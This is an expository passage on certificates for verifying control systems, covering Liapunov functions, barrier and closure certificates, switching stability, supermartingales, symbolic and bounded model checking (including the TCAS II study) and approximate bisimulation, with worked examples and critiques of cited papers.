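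Counting each step as one unit of time is crude for a real lift. *Modelling and Analysis of Hybrid Control Systems* (Zhang and Mackworth, 1999) treats the lift as a hybrid system, and Zhang's thesis already contains a continuous model. In that model, the floors are 2 metres apart, the lift has a mass and a friction coefficient of 1, and the motor moves it up or down with a constant force of 0.5. When the lift comes within 15 centimetres of a floor where it should stop, a second control law takes over and pulls it towards the floor. Serving a floor takes 5 seconds. By Newton's law, the lift needs about 4.7 seconds from rest to get within 15 centimetres of the next floor, so four moves and three stops take about 34 seconds. The timing functions can express this by giving each step its own duration m(s).

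Zhang did not prove that the continuous layer carries out the commands of the discrete one. She simulated the complete system and reported that it worked correctly. Her main requirement was that a lift told to stop while passing a floor should stay at that floor, and a Liapunov function can help to prove this. Let d be the lift's distance from the floor, positive above it and negative below. With Zhang's settings the stopping law gives

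d″ = −3.3d − 11d′

Under this law the lift moves like a weight on a spring with strong friction, and its energy ½(d′)² + 1.65d² changes at the rate −11(d′)², so it never rises. The lift's speed is at most 0.5 metres per second when the law takes effect, so its energy is at most about 0.162 and it never gets more than about 31 centimetres from the floor. The next floor becomes the nearer one only at a distance of 1 metre, so the controller keeps the same target, and by LaSalle's principle the lift comes to rest there. Solving the equation gives a tighter bound, since it shows that a lift arriving at the edge of the 15-centimetre zone moves steadily towards the floor and never leaves the zone again.

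## Certificates for safety, switching, repetition and chance

The energy of the stopping lift showed both that the lift stays near its floor and that it comes to rest. Many later certificates prove only one of these properties, and others extend the idea to systems that switch between control laws, repeat tasks for ever or behave randomly.

### Barriers

In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates, which prove that a system never enters a set of unsafe states. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Closure Certificates*, give the conditions for systems that move in steps. A function B of the state is a barrier certificate if

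- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- B(x′) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0 and the system can step from x to x′.

By induction, B is at most 0 at every state that a trace visits, so no trace visits an unsafe state. For a differential equation, B′ ≤ 0 everywhere can replace the third condition. Take x′ = −x again, with starting states |x| ≤ 1 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 2, and let B = x² − 2. B is at most −1 at the start and at least 2 in the unsafe set, and its derivative is −2x², so the system is safe.

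A trace can become unsafe only by crossing the boundary B = 0, so it is enough to require B′ < 0 on that boundary instead of B′ ≤ 0 everywhere. This works because B cannot be falling at the moment when it rises above 0. Requiring only B′ ≤ 0 on the boundary is too weak. Suppose x′ = 1, the system starts at or below −1, and the states from 1 upwards are unsafe. With B = x³, the boundary is the single state x = 0, and B′ = 3x² is zero there. The weaker condition therefore holds, yet every trace crosses the boundary and reaches the unsafe states.

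Zhang's 1994 rules can prove anything that barrier certificates can, because B ≤ 0 would serve as the invariant for the automaton's safe state. Barrier certificates are more practical because the invariant is a single inequality and a computer can search for B within a fixed family, such as the polynomials of degree 4.

### Reaching a goal and avoiding a hazard

A barrier shows that traces stay out of an unsafe set, whereas a Liapunov function shows that they move towards a goal. A barrier does not guarantee progress, since x² − 2 is also a barrier for x′ = 0, where the state never changes. A Liapunov function does not guarantee that traces avoid hazards on the way to the goal.

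Suppose a robot heads straight for the origin, with x₁′ = −x₁ and x₂′ = −x₂. It starts with x₁ between 1.5 and 2 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, and there is a pit of radius 0.25 centred on (0, 1). The squared distance V = x₁² + x₂² falls along every trace, so the robot gets arbitrarily close to the origin. But V is at least 2.25 at the start and at most about 1.56 in the pit, so any sublevel set that contains the starting states also contains the pit. The barrier B = x₂² − 0.5 proves that the robot avoids the pit, because B is at most −0.25 at the start and at least 0.06 in the pit, and its derivative, −2x₂², is never positive.

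A better-shaped function can do both jobs here. The function x₁² + 20x₂² also falls along every trace, and it is at most 9 at the start and at least 11.25 in the pit. In general, a non-negative function V proves that a system reaches its goal and avoids a hazard on the way if there are numbers c and ε > 0 such that

- V ≤ c at every starting state,
- V > c at every hazardous state,
- V′ ≤ −ε wherever V ≤ c, except in the goal.

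Until the trace reaches the goal, V keeps falling and so stays at or below c, where there is no hazard. Since V cannot go below zero, the trace reaches the goal within time c/ε.

These conditions stop applying once the robot arrives, so they allow it to leave again and fall into the pit. If it must avoid the pit for ever, the proof needs a barrier that still holds after arrival. Using two separate functions also has an advantage over using one, because V has to decrease only where B ≤ 0, and the barrier rules out everywhere else. In the 1994 rules, this amounts to using B ≤ 0 as the invariant and V as the Liapunov function.

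### Switching between stable systems

Engineers have good reasons to let a controller switch. Lin and Antsaklis point out that for some nonlinear systems no smooth control law achieves asymptotic stability, while a switching one does. But switching can also destroy stability, as in Michael Branicky's well-known example with two linear systems:

- Mode 1: x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + x₂,  x₂′ = −10x₁ − 0.1x₂
- Mode 2: x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + 10x₂,  x₂′ = −x₁ − 0.1x₂

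Each mode is asymptotically stable by itself. In mode 1, V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² has derivative −0.2V₁, and in mode 2, V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² has derivative −0.2V₂. Trajectories in both modes spiral clockwise into the origin, along tall, narrow ellipses in mode 1 and low, wide ones in mode 2.

Suppose the controller switches modes whenever the state crosses an axis, using mode 1 where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and mode 2 where they have the same sign. From (1, 0), mode 1 carries the state down a tall ellipse to about (0, −3.01), and mode 2 then carries it along a wide ellipse to about (−9.05, 0). The distance from the origin triples with every quarter turn, and a full turn, which takes about two units of time, multiplies it by 82. If the modes are swapped, the distance shrinks to less than a third with every quarter turn.

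A common Liapunov function is a single V that decreases in every mode, and it proves stability however the controller switches. This pair of modes has none, because one way of switching drives the state away from the origin. If the coefficient 0.1 is replaced by a larger number a, the derivative of x₁² + x₂² is at most (9 − 2a)(x₁² + x₂²) in both modes, so x₁² + x₂² is a common Liapunov function when a is above 4.5.

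Without a common function, a designer can use multiple Liapunov functions, one for each mode. The simplest condition is that each function falls while its mode is active and that, at each switch, the new mode's function starts no higher than the old mode's function ended. The safe way of switching meets this condition. When the controller leaves mode 2 on the vertical axis, V₂ is 10x₂² and V₁ is x₂². The same tenfold drop occurs at the switch on the horizontal axis.

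Branicky's weaker condition allows the value to rise at a switch, provided that each time a mode comes on, its function is no higher than it was the last time that mode came on. With finitely many modes, this gives stability. If the value also shrinks by a fixed proportion each time a mode comes on, the state converges.

This weaker condition is useful when a controller must stay in each mode for at least some minimum time, called the dwell time. In the example, neither function is more than ten times the other, so a switch multiplies the value by at most 10. With a dwell time of 12 units, each stay multiplies the value by at most e^(−2.4), or about 0.09. Each stay and the switch after it then multiply the value by at most 0.91, so the state converges regardless of when the controller switches after the dwell time. Any dwell time above 11.51 works. This limit is nearly exact, because a controller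 that switches every 11.42 units, after 23 quarter turns, can make the distance grow by 0.9% per stay.

The 1994 rules allow a different function for each mode, since the mode is part of the system's state, but the function may not rise at a switch unless the automaton is in a recurrent state. The dwell-time argument fits these rules if the state also includes a clock c that restarts at each switch. For a dwell time of 12, the new function is the active mode's function multiplied by 10^(c/12), with the multiplier held at 10 once c passes 12. This product falls during each stay in a mode. At a switch, the multiplier drops tenfold, which offsets the rise in the original function.

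### Transition invariants

Barriers offer a crude way to prove a temporal specification. Murali and colleagues describe a method that searches, for every path from the start to an accepting location in the automaton for the negated specification, for a barrier showing that the system cannot follow two successive edges of that path. If every path has such a barrier, no trace reaches an accepting location. This is stricter than the specification, which allows finitely many visits, so the method fails on a correct system that visits an accepting location several times and then never returns. Unrolling the automaton once, to allow one visit, sometimes helps, but Murali and colleagues prove that unrolling it further adds nothing.

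In 2004, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko found a better approach for programs, which uses transition invariants. A transition invariant is a relation that contains every pair (s, s′) where the program can reach s and then get from s to s′ in one or more steps. If the relation is a finite union of well-founded relations, the program terminates.

For example, over any stretch of the delivery robot's journey, either the number of deliveries left decreases or, if the robot made no delivery, the distance to the next door decreases. Both relations are well-founded, so the robot finishes. Unlike the pair of numbers used earlier as a rank, which put deliveries first, a transition invariant needs no order of priority.

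The relation must cover stretches of every length, not just single steps. For example, a bit that flips between 0 and 1 forever goes up or down at every step, and "up" and "down" are both well-founded on two values. But after two flips the bit returns to its starting value, and neither relation contains a pair of equal values.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose some trace is infinite, and label each pair of moments with one of the relations that contains the corresponding pair of states. By Ramsey's theorem, some infinite set of moments has the same label on every pair. The states at those moments form an infinite descending sequence in one relation, which is impossible because that relation is well-founded.

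### Closure certificates

Murali and colleagues turned transition invariants into real-valued functions for systems with continuous states. Their closure certificate is a function T of two states, with T(x, y) ≥ 0 whenever the system can get from x to y. For safety it must satisfy, for some ξ > 0,

- T(x, x′) ≥ 0 for every step from x to x′,
- T(x, y) ≥ 0 whenever T(x′, y) ≥ 0 and the system can step from x to x′,
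- T(x₀, u) ≤ −ξ for every starting state x₀ and unsafe state u.

The first two conditions give T(x₀, y) ≥ 0 for every later state y of a trace that starts at x₀, so the third condition implies that no later state is unsafe. The starting state needs a separate check, which the definition omits. For example, a system that starts at 2 and then moves to 0 satisfies the definition with T(x, y) = −y even if 2 is unsafe.

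With this check added, closure certificates can be much simpler than barriers. In one example, the system starts at 1, 3 or 5, the unsafe states are 2 and 4, and every state moves to 0. A polynomial barrier must change sign between each consecutive pair of integers from 1 to 5, so it needs degree at least 4, but the linear function T(x, y) = −y is a closure certificate. By adding more such points, Murali and colleagues can rule out polynomial barriers of any fixed degree.

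Murali and colleagues' practical example is less convincing. The phase x of an oscillator starts between 1.40 and 1.75, steps to roughly x − 0.532x² + 1.69, and is unsafe between 2.44 and 2.79. They found a linear closure certificate, 10 − 4.094y, and report that no linear barrier certificate can prove the system safe. But x − 2.3 is a barrier certificate by their own definition. It is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe range, and because no phase steps above 2.17, it is negative after every step. Their search probably required the barrier never to rise from one step to the next, which is easier to compute with but stricter than the definition.

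For persistence, the traces must visit some region F only finitely often. The first two conditions stay the same, T must be bounded, and the third becomes

- if y and z are in F, T(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then T(x₀, z) ≤ T(x₀, y) − ξ.

Each later visit to F therefore lowers T(x₀, ·) by at least ξ. The value is never negative along a trace, so the trace can visit F only finitely many times. For a temporal specification, F is the set of pairs of a system state and an accepting automaton location.

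The requirement that T be bounded is needlessly restrictive. If T never exceeds M, no trace can visit F more than about M/ξ times. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 doubles at each step until it reaches 1, and F is the open interval from 0 to ½. Every trace leaves F, but a trace that starts at 1/2ⁿ visits it n − 1 times, so no bounded T exists. The 1994 rules handle this system because the number of visits still to come is finite at each state. Closure certificates would also handle it if the bound were dropped, since the argument above relies only on the value at the first visit being finite.

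For persistence, the two methods are otherwise equally strong. A bounded Liapunov function from the 1994 rules can be converted into a closure certificate, and a closure certificate limits the number of visits, which then serves as a Liapunov function. The advantage of a closure certificate is again the shape of the function, but it needs twice as many variables as the plant, so a plant with ten variables needs a certificate with twenty. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls certificates over single states "inherently conservative" for properties beyond safety, which is true of barriers but not of functions that count the bad visits still to come.

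In later work, *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) constructs a controller along with its certificate by combining conditions for sets that the system must visit finitely often with conditions for sets it must visit infinitely often. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, make the functions simpler still by using several that cover single steps, then pairs of steps, and so on until together they cover stretches of every length.

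*Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) uses several functions jointly as one certificate. For example, suppose a system swaps two numbers x and y at every step, both start at or below 1, and x ≥ 2 is unsafe. The inequalities x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 together prove safety, because every swap preserves them. No single linear inequality is enough. If we only know that x ≤ 1, y might be 5, and the next swap would make x equal to 5.

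### Functions that fall on average

If a system behaves randomly, requiring a function to fall on every possible step is usually too strict. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value after the next step is never more than its present value. For safety, if V is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from any safe state, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of V. This is because, if each trace is frozen when it first becomes unsafe, the average of V over all traces never exceeds its starting value. Since V is at least 1 on every frozen trace and never negative on the others, the fraction of traces that are frozen is at most that starting value.

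A gambler with £1 bets £1 at a time on a fair coin until he has either nothing or £100. His money divided by 100 starts at 0.01, stays the same on average and equals 1 if he reaches £100, so his chance of reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100.

If V is non-negative and falls on average by at least some ε > 0 at every step taken outside the goal, the system reaches the goal with probability 1. It does so in at most V/ε steps on average, where V is taken at the starting state. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced these functions for programs and called them ranking supermartingales.

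*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a random walk that starts between 2 and 3. Each step moves it by a random amount between −2 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, so it drifts down by 0.5 on average. With V = x + 2, the walk takes at most 10 steps on average to reach 0 or below. The paper then adds a trap that holds the walk in place for ever if it passes 100. This rules out a proof that the walk visits the negative half of the line infinitely often with probability 1. The paper therefore combines a safety function, which bounds the chance of falling into the trap, with a function that proves progress when the walk avoids it. With a linear safety function, it proves that the probability is at least 0.9999.

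This bound is extremely loose. The function e^(x−100) is at least 1 above 100, and one step of the walk multiplies it by 0.86 on average. By the safety rule, the probability of ever being trapped is at most e^(−97), less than 1 in 10⁴². The program of Henzinger and colleagues searched only for linear functions. It also proved, again with probability at least 0.9999, that the walk stays at or below 100 until it reaches 0, and that it reaches 0 and never passes 100, even afterwards.

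### What the probabilities promise

A property that holds with probability 1 may still fail on some traces. A fair coin tossed forever eventually shows heads with probability 1, although an endless run of tails is a possible trace. An event that eventually occurs with probability 1 may also have no deadline, and its average waiting time may even be infinite.

A guarantee that holds "with probability at least p" allows the system to fail with probability up to 1 − p each time it starts. A robot that completes each mission with probability 0.9999 has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 independent missions. Both guarantees also depend on the model's probabilities being right.

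Some safety properties have probability 0 however good the controller is. If a room has at least one chance in a million of leaving its temperature band in any hour, it will eventually leave with probability 1. Normally distributed noise has this effect on any bounded set, since there is always some chance of a large enough disturbance. St-Aubin and Mackworth (2004), in *Probabilistic Constraint Nets*, simulated a system that settles at 0 or 2 without noise, depending on where it starts. With noise, it hovered around 0 until a disturbance pushed it to 2 at about time 12, and another pushed it back at about time 35. Such a system can realistically be required to satisfy recurrence but not persistence.

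### Probabilistic constraint nets

St-Aubin and Mackworth extended constraint nets with components that output random numbers. The mean and other parameters of the distribution can come from elsewhere in the net. They also replaced the deadlines in timed for-all automata with limits on average times. They prove only that untimed specifications hold with probability 1, and they wrongly equate this with every trace being acceptable.

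The invariants work as before and must still hold after every step that has a positive probability. In stable states, the Liapunov function must not increase on average. In bad states, the discrete-time rule requires only that at least one possible step lower the function by ε. This is enough if the system is finite and the automaton is deterministic, because a trace that kept returning to bad states would have infinitely many chances to leave them along a path that lowers the function, each with at least some fixed positive probability of success.

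The rule is unsound in an infinite system. Suppose a robot moves one metre towards its goal with probability ¼ and one metre away with probability ¾. At every step there is a chance that its distance will fall, so it satisfies the rule, but from one metre away it has only a one-in-three chance of ever reaching the goal. St-Aubin and Mackworth's version for general time structures requires the distance to fall on average. The robot fails this test because its distance grows by an average of half a metre per step.

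A test of the method used a lift with three floors, random friction and passengers who arrive at random. The discrete model of this lift is finite, so a program can find the average times by solving one linear equation per state. A passenger going from the first floor to the third takes 29.6 units of time on average, within the specified limit of 40.

Even with a mean of 29.6, nearly a third of trips could take over 90 units. By also computing the average squared time, St-Aubin and Mackworth showed that at most 12% of trips take that long. Their two averages imply a variance of at most about 96, and the one-sided Chebyshev inequality then lowers the bound to about 3%.

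### Chance and temporal logic together

In *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) gave the first supermartingale certificates for all ω-regular properties, which are those that Büchi automata can specify. Their certificates prove that a property holds with probability 1. Henzinger and colleagues later gave certificates that prove a property holds with probability at least p. Both methods are sound but incomplete, so a correct system may have no certificate of the required kind.

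Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, illustrate the difficulty using a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. Once he is in debt, he can keep borrowing, but the coin is then biased against him. The claim is that he eventually falls into debt and stays there for ever. He falls into debt with probability 1, but the average time this takes is infinite. A ranking supermartingale would have to fall by a fixed ε on average at each step, which would make the average time finite, so none exists.

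Abate and Ichtchenko split the proof into two parts:

1. From debt, the probability of ever becoming solvent again is bounded below 1. If the gambler wins 40% of his bets while in debt, it is at most ⅔. The chance that he climbs out again and again without end is therefore zero.
2. From solvency, he falls into debt with probability 1. Let W be his wealth plus 1 while he is solvent, and 0 while he is in debt. While he is solvent, W does not change on average, but at each bet it falls by 1 with probability ½. A non-negative supermartingale settles down with probability 1, and W cannot settle while it moves by 1 at every bet, so it must reach 0.

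For properties that hold only with probability p, they add a region that the system leaves with probability at most slightly more than 1 − p, and they prove the property for traces that stay inside it. They show that suitable regions always exist, even when the state is continuous. The method also needs a complete rule for proving that a random system reaches a set with probability 1. The known complete rules cover only systems whose states can be listed one by one, which includes the casino but excludes a robot whose position is a real number.

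## Symbolic sets and symbolic models of continuous systems

Listing ten states is enough to check a small thermostat. An aircraft's collision-avoidance logic has too many states to list, and a real room has infinitely many possible temperatures. Symbolic methods replace the list with a shorter representation, but "symbolic" has three different meanings.

In *Agents, Bodies, Constraints, Dynamics, and Evolution*, Mackworth (2009) describes the Liapunov techniques he used with Zhang as "generalized for symbolic as well as numerical techniques". Their rules assign a number to each state, but the state itself can be anything, including a lift's direction or the bits that coordinate the jar-capping robot. Mackworth had a practical reason to want this. His group's first soccer robots had a planner on top of a numerical controller, and he recalls that this arrangement was very unstable as programmers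 added new behaviours and was hard to debug, let alone prove anything about.

In model checking, "symbolic" usually means that a formula stands for a set of states. For example, "T ≤ 19" stands for every state in which the room temperature T is at most 19. In control engineering, a symbolic model is a finite model in which each symbol stands for a region of a continuous space.

### Sets written as formulas

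Suppose an autopilot stores an altimeter reading X and a backup Y, each a 15-bit number. It takes a new reading X, which may have any value, copies X to Y, and repeats these two steps forever. A bit d is true while a copy is due. At the start, d is false and X = Y = 0. The designer wants to prove that X = Y whenever no copy is due.

The proof collects reachable states in rounds, with formulas in place of lists:

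1. The starting set is "not d, X = 0 and Y = 0".
2. Taking a reading adds "d and Y = 0".
3. Copying adds "not d and X = Y".
4. Taking another reading adds "d", with any X and Y.
5. Copying now leads only to states with "not d and X = Y", which the set already contains.

The set has stopped growing, so it is a fixed point and contains every reachable state. Its formula is "d or X = Y", which proves the claim. The formula represents 1,073,774,592 states, and the computation found it without enumerating them.

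A program also needs a formula R(s, s′) that is true when the system can step from s to s′. The states reachable in one step from a set S are those s′ for which some s satisfies both S(s) and R(s, s′). The program removes the quantifier "some s" one bit at a time, because some value of a bit b makes a formula F true exactly when F is true with b = 0 or with b = 1.

A similar search checks liveness. To determine whether a finite system can visit bad states infinitely often, the search starts with all the reachable bad states. In each round, it removes those from which no path of one or more steps leads to a bad state still in the set. If any states remain when the set stops shrinking, the specification fails. For the punctual thermostat that covers 10 to 30 degrees, the first round removes 18 and 22 degrees, the second removes 17 and 23, and the seventh removes 12. Seven is also the rank of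 a room at 12 degrees, so the search constructs the Liapunov function as it runs.

### Decision diagrams

These computations help only if the formulas stay short and the program can check whether two of them describe the same set. Binary decision diagrams are one way to achieve this. A set can be represented by a tree of yes-or-no questions about the bits, asked in a fixed order, with "true" or "false" at the end of each path. A decision diagram is this tree with identical subtrees merged and questions whose answers make no difference removed. For a given order of the bits, every set has exactly one diagram, so the program can detect a fixed point by comparing two diagrams.

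The order in which a decision diagram tests bits can greatly affect its size. Suppose a diagram decides whether two 15-bit numbers, X and Y, are equal. If it tests the first bit of X, the first bit of Y, the second bit of X, and so on, it has to store only one bit at a time and needs three decision nodes per pair of bits, or 45 in total. If it tests all of X before any of Y, it has to store the whole of X and needs 98,301 nodes.

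Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998) ran into this problem in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*. Their model checker, SMV, kept the bits of each number together, so they first had to represent altitudes with only 4 bits, which meant that 400 feet and 1,000 feet could become the same value. They then wrote scripts that defined the arithmetic bit by bit, which let them interleave the bits and use 15 for each altitude. The number of states rose from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁵, but the running time and the size of the diagrams less than tripled.

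Every decision diagram for the product of two variable numbers is provably large, whatever order its variables are in.

### Bounded checking with solvers

Another approach, bounded model checking, avoids building the set of reachable states and tests only whether a fault can occur within k steps. It makes k + 1 copies of the state variables and writes one formula that is true when s₀ is a starting state, each state leads to the next under R, and at least one of them is unsafe. A SAT solver then looks for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula, and any it finds give a counterexample. The solver tries values, works out their consequences and adds a new constraint after each dead end.

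For a specification such as ◇□(19 ≤ T ≤ 21), the formula instead requires the last state to equal an earlier one, with a bad state in between. On the late thermostat, the solver finds no counterexample for k up to 7 and finds the eight-state cycle at k = 8.

Finding nothing at k = 7 proved very little there. Induction can prove safety for all time, using the safety claim itself as the invariant. The solver then looks for a single step from a safe state to an unsafe one. For the earlier system that swaps x and y at every step, with both starting at or below 1, the claim x ≤ 1 alone fails this test. A stronger version, k-induction, assumes that several states in a row are safe. With two, the proof works without a second inequality. If x ≤ 1 in two successive states, both numbers are at most 1, since the second x is the first y, and the next x is one of them.

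SMT solvers extend SAT solvers to formulas that contain arithmetic. One part of the solver assigns true or false to each inequality, and another checks whether any numbers fit that assignment. The variables can be real numbers, so a single formula can cover every starting temperature between 16 and 18 degrees.

### The collision-avoidance study

Chan and colleagues wanted to know whether a technique that had worked on circuits would also work on a large software specification. They chose the specification of TCAS II, a system that US regulators require on most commercial aircraft. TCAS II tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb or descend when one comes too close. They translated the part of the 400-page specification that decides what to tell the pilot, about 30% of the whole. They worked from preliminary versions, mainly one dated March 1993.

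The model had 227 Boolean variables, 134 of them for altitudes and rates of climb. It had about 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ states, of which at least 9.6 × 10⁵⁶ were reachable. Two functions needed multiplication or division, so Chan and colleagues let the results of those functions take any value. They also modelled only one intruding aircraft, and let the part that tracks it behave almost arbitrarily.

| Property | Result | Time |
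|---|---|---|
| Conflicting transitions are never possible at the same time | false | 387 s |
| Only one case of the formula for the displayed climb rate applies at a time | false | 290 s |
| Every round of internal events comes to an end | true | 58 s |
| No advice to descend below 1,000 feet | true | 167 s |
| No advice to descend faster below 1,450 feet | false | 194 s |
| Advice to climb comes with a displayed rate of at least 1,500 feet per minute | false | 326 s |

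The failures differ considerably in importance. Earlier researchers had found the conflicting transitions, which were absent from a later version of the specification. The overlapping cases were a false alarm, because in the counterexample the other aircraft's logic reversed its advice in a way that the full specification forbids. The problem disappeared once the model included this restriction. The failure at 1,450 feet came from a typing error, ">" for "≤", which Chan and colleagues had noticed while translating.

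The last failure was new to them and is the study's most impressive result. The system first advises a descent, then a faster descent at 2,500 feet per minute, and then reverses and advises a climb. The display, however, still shows a target descent rate of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The scenario takes 23 transitions, and a tester would have found it only by thinking to try that particular reversal.

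Letting parts of a model behave arbitrarily adds traces and removes none, so a property that holds on every trace of the looser model also holds for the original. A counterexample must be checked, because it may rely on a trace the original doesn't have. The "true" result at 1,000 feet is a little weaker than this suggests, because Chan and colleagues had to constrain the other aircraft's logic to get it, and they treated altitudes as whole numbers. They also didn't model pilots or flight, so they could not check that two aircraft following the advice would miss each other.

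### A robot's rules

The same technique can check whether a robot's rules are consistent and stable. Qu and Veres (2018), in *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, represent the robot's beliefs and options as variables that are true, false or, in some cases, unknown. Rules such as "if the object falls, it breaks" set variables based on the values of others, and all the rules that apply act at once. The rules are inconsistent if two of them give the same variable opposite values. They are stable if the variables settle whatever their starting values.

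In one example, a household robot sees something rolling across a table, which may be a glass or only a patch of light. If the robot believes both that an object is rolling and that no real object is there, either choice goes wrong. Doing nothing lets the glass break, and reaching out means handling something that does not exist. The check detects the conflict, so the robot can consult more sensors.

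We now add two plausible rules: the robot stops the object if it is going to be useless, and otherwise leaves it alone. When a real object is rolling, each step sets "falls" to the opposite of the previous value of "stop", "breaks" to the previous value of "falls", "useless" to that of "breaks", and "stop" to that of "useless". There is no settled state, because "stop" would have to equal its own opposite. If the robot starts by deciding to stop the object, it goes through eight combinations of values and returns to the start.

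This stability question does not involve distance. If the rules are consistent, Qu and Veres find all the equilibria, search backwards for every state that leads to one, and check that these states include all the starting states. The number of rounds the search takes to reach a state is the number of steps needed to settle from that state, which is again a ranking function.

Checking the obvious temporal formula, which states separately for each variable that it settles, is much slower than the backward search. On a system with 352 variables and 2.7 × 10⁹⁸ reachable states, the formula took 73 seconds and the backward search took 0.022 seconds. The test systems were repeated rings of 32 variables in which each variable switches on the next. Decision diagrams work well on regular structures like these, so a less regular set of rules might take longer.

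The result also depends on how the robot executes its rules. If it executes one rule at a time, a rule set that was stable can loop forever because a rule that would break the loop is never executed. Qu and Veres therefore consider a fairness assumption, that a rule which is applicable infinitely often is also executed infinitely often. This assumption restores stability for some rule sets but not all.

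### Continuous flow in formulas

For quantities that change at constant rates, sets of linear inequalities can describe exactly which states are reachable. Such a set is called a polyhedron. Take the thermostat that warms the room by 2 degrees an hour and switches off at 22. It starts with the furnace on, anywhere between 16 and 18 degrees. After c hours with the furnace still on, the possible states satisfy

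16 + 2c ≤ T ≤ 18 + 2c,  c ≥ 0,  T ≤ 22

Setting T = 22 gives 2 ≤ c ≤ 3, so the furnace first switches off after two to three hours. A program can then repeat the computation from this set with the furnace off. PHAVer, which checked the thermostat with open switching points, computes with polyhedra in this way. The search may keep producing new polyhedra forever. For some systems this is unavoidable, because reachability is undecidable even when the rates are constant.

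The states reached along curved traces usually do not form a polyhedron, so the common remedy is to enclose them in a larger set of a simple shape. *Abstraction of Dynamical Systems by Timed Automata* (Wisniewski and Sloth, 2011) mentions ellipsoids and cubes among the shapes in use. If the larger set does not touch the hazard, the system is safe; otherwise, the program has to try a tighter shape.

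Continuous flow poses a different difficulty for SMT solvers. The formula for a time interval must require a condition to hold at every moment in it, and most solvers handle such requirements badly. Checking only the two ends is not enough. Suppose someone throws a ball upwards under a ceiling 4 metres high, and without the ceiling its height after t seconds would be 10t − 5t² metres. This height is 0 at 0 and 2 seconds but 5 metres at 1 second, so a model that checks only the ends lets the ball pass through the ceiling and come back.

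Cimatti, Mover and Tonetta, in *Quantifier-free encoding of invariants for hybrid systems*, avoid this by requiring that the height either never falls or never rises during a single stretch. Its highest point is then at one of the ends, so checking the ends is enough. The ball's velocity is 10 − 10t, so the solver has to split the flight at t = 1, where the height would be 5 metres, and it detects the collision.

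The new requirement also says "throughout the stretch", but it concerns the derivative, which for a polynomial has a lower degree. Repeating the trick eventually leaves a linear expression, for which the ends suffice. A polynomial of degree d needs at most d(d − 1)/2 splits. (Cimatti and colleagues give this as the number of pieces, but the ball needs one split and two pieces.)

A thermostat with realistic exponential heating is even easier, because the temperature moves in one direction while the heater setting stays the same. For some linear systems, Cimatti and colleagues replace an exponential of time with a new variable z, which turns the formulas into polynomials. The model can then no longer contain a clock, since the elapsed time would be a logarithm of z. Their tests also showed that the available solvers for non-linear arithmetic could not handle large problems.

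### Approximate bisimulation

Model checkers for finite systems are well developed, so one way to verify a continuous system is to replace it with a finite one and check that instead. We then need to know what a result about the finite system proves about the original. Computer scientists have long used bisimulation to justify such replacements. Two systems are bisimilar if their states can be paired so that paired states look the same and, whenever either system takes a step from a paired state, the other can take a step such that the resulting states are also paired.

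For physical quantities this is too strict. A model with finitely many symbols displays only finitely many temperatures, so it can never look exactly like a room. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, therefore allowed an error. In the version that Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, use, a relation between the states of two systems is an ε-approximate bisimulation if, for every related pair (x, q),

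- the observed values of x and q differ by at most ε,
- for every step from x to some x′ there is a step from q to some q′ such that x′ and q′ are related,
- for every step from q to some q′ there is a step from x to some x′ such that x′ and q′ are related.

Every state of each system must also have at least one partner. With ε = 0 this is ordinary bisimulation.

Consider the system x⁺ = 0.5x + u, where x lies between −1 and 1 and the controller chooses u so as to keep it there. Lay a grid with spacing η over the interval, and let each grid point q move to the grid point nearest to 0.5q + u, or to either one if two are equally near. Call x and q related if they are at most ε apart. After a step with the same u, the exact values are at most 0.5ε apart, and rounding adds at most η/2. The new states are therefore related as long as

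0.5ε + η/2 ≤ ε

which means η ≤ ε. A precision of 0.1 needs a spacing of at most 0.1, and 21 grid points cover the interval.

The proof works because |x − q| is a new kind of Liapunov function, one that measures the distance between two traces instead of the distance from a goal. It halves at every step if both traces receive the same commands. Its sublevel set |x − q| ≤ ε is an invariant of the system and the model running side by side. Girard and Pappas use the term "bisimulation functions" for Liapunov-like functions that bound the distance between two systems.

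Results about the model carry over to the system with a margin of ε, so if the model never reaches 0.6, the system never reaches 0.7. However, the model loses finer detail. When u = 0, every trace of the system converges to zero, but the model can stay at 0.1 forever because half of 0.1 is equally close to 0 and 0.1. A model checker can therefore prove that the system ends up within 0.2 of zero, but it can't prove a tighter bound.

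### From a grid to a controller

For a system in continuous time, Pola and colleagues look at the state every τ seconds and let the controller change its command only at those moments. They prove that a grid with spacing η, together with a list of commands with spacing μ, has precision ε if

β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η/2 ≤ ε

Here β(ε, τ) bounds how far apart two traces can be after τ seconds if they start ε apart and receive the same commands, and γ(μ) accounts for the error from rounding the commands. Both bounds follow from a Liapunov function V(x, y) for the distance between two traces. For a linear system, V can be an ordinary Liapunov function with x − y in place of x, because the difference between two traces obeys the same equation without the commands.

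For the spring with friction, the earlier Liapunov function bounds the distance after one sampling interval τ by 1.62e^(−0.276τ) times its starting value. With τ = 1 this factor is above 1 and no grid satisfies the condition, but with τ = 4 it is 0.54 and a spacing of 0.65ε is fine enough in two dimensions. The guarantee covers only the sampling times, so a longer τ leaves more of the motion unchecked.

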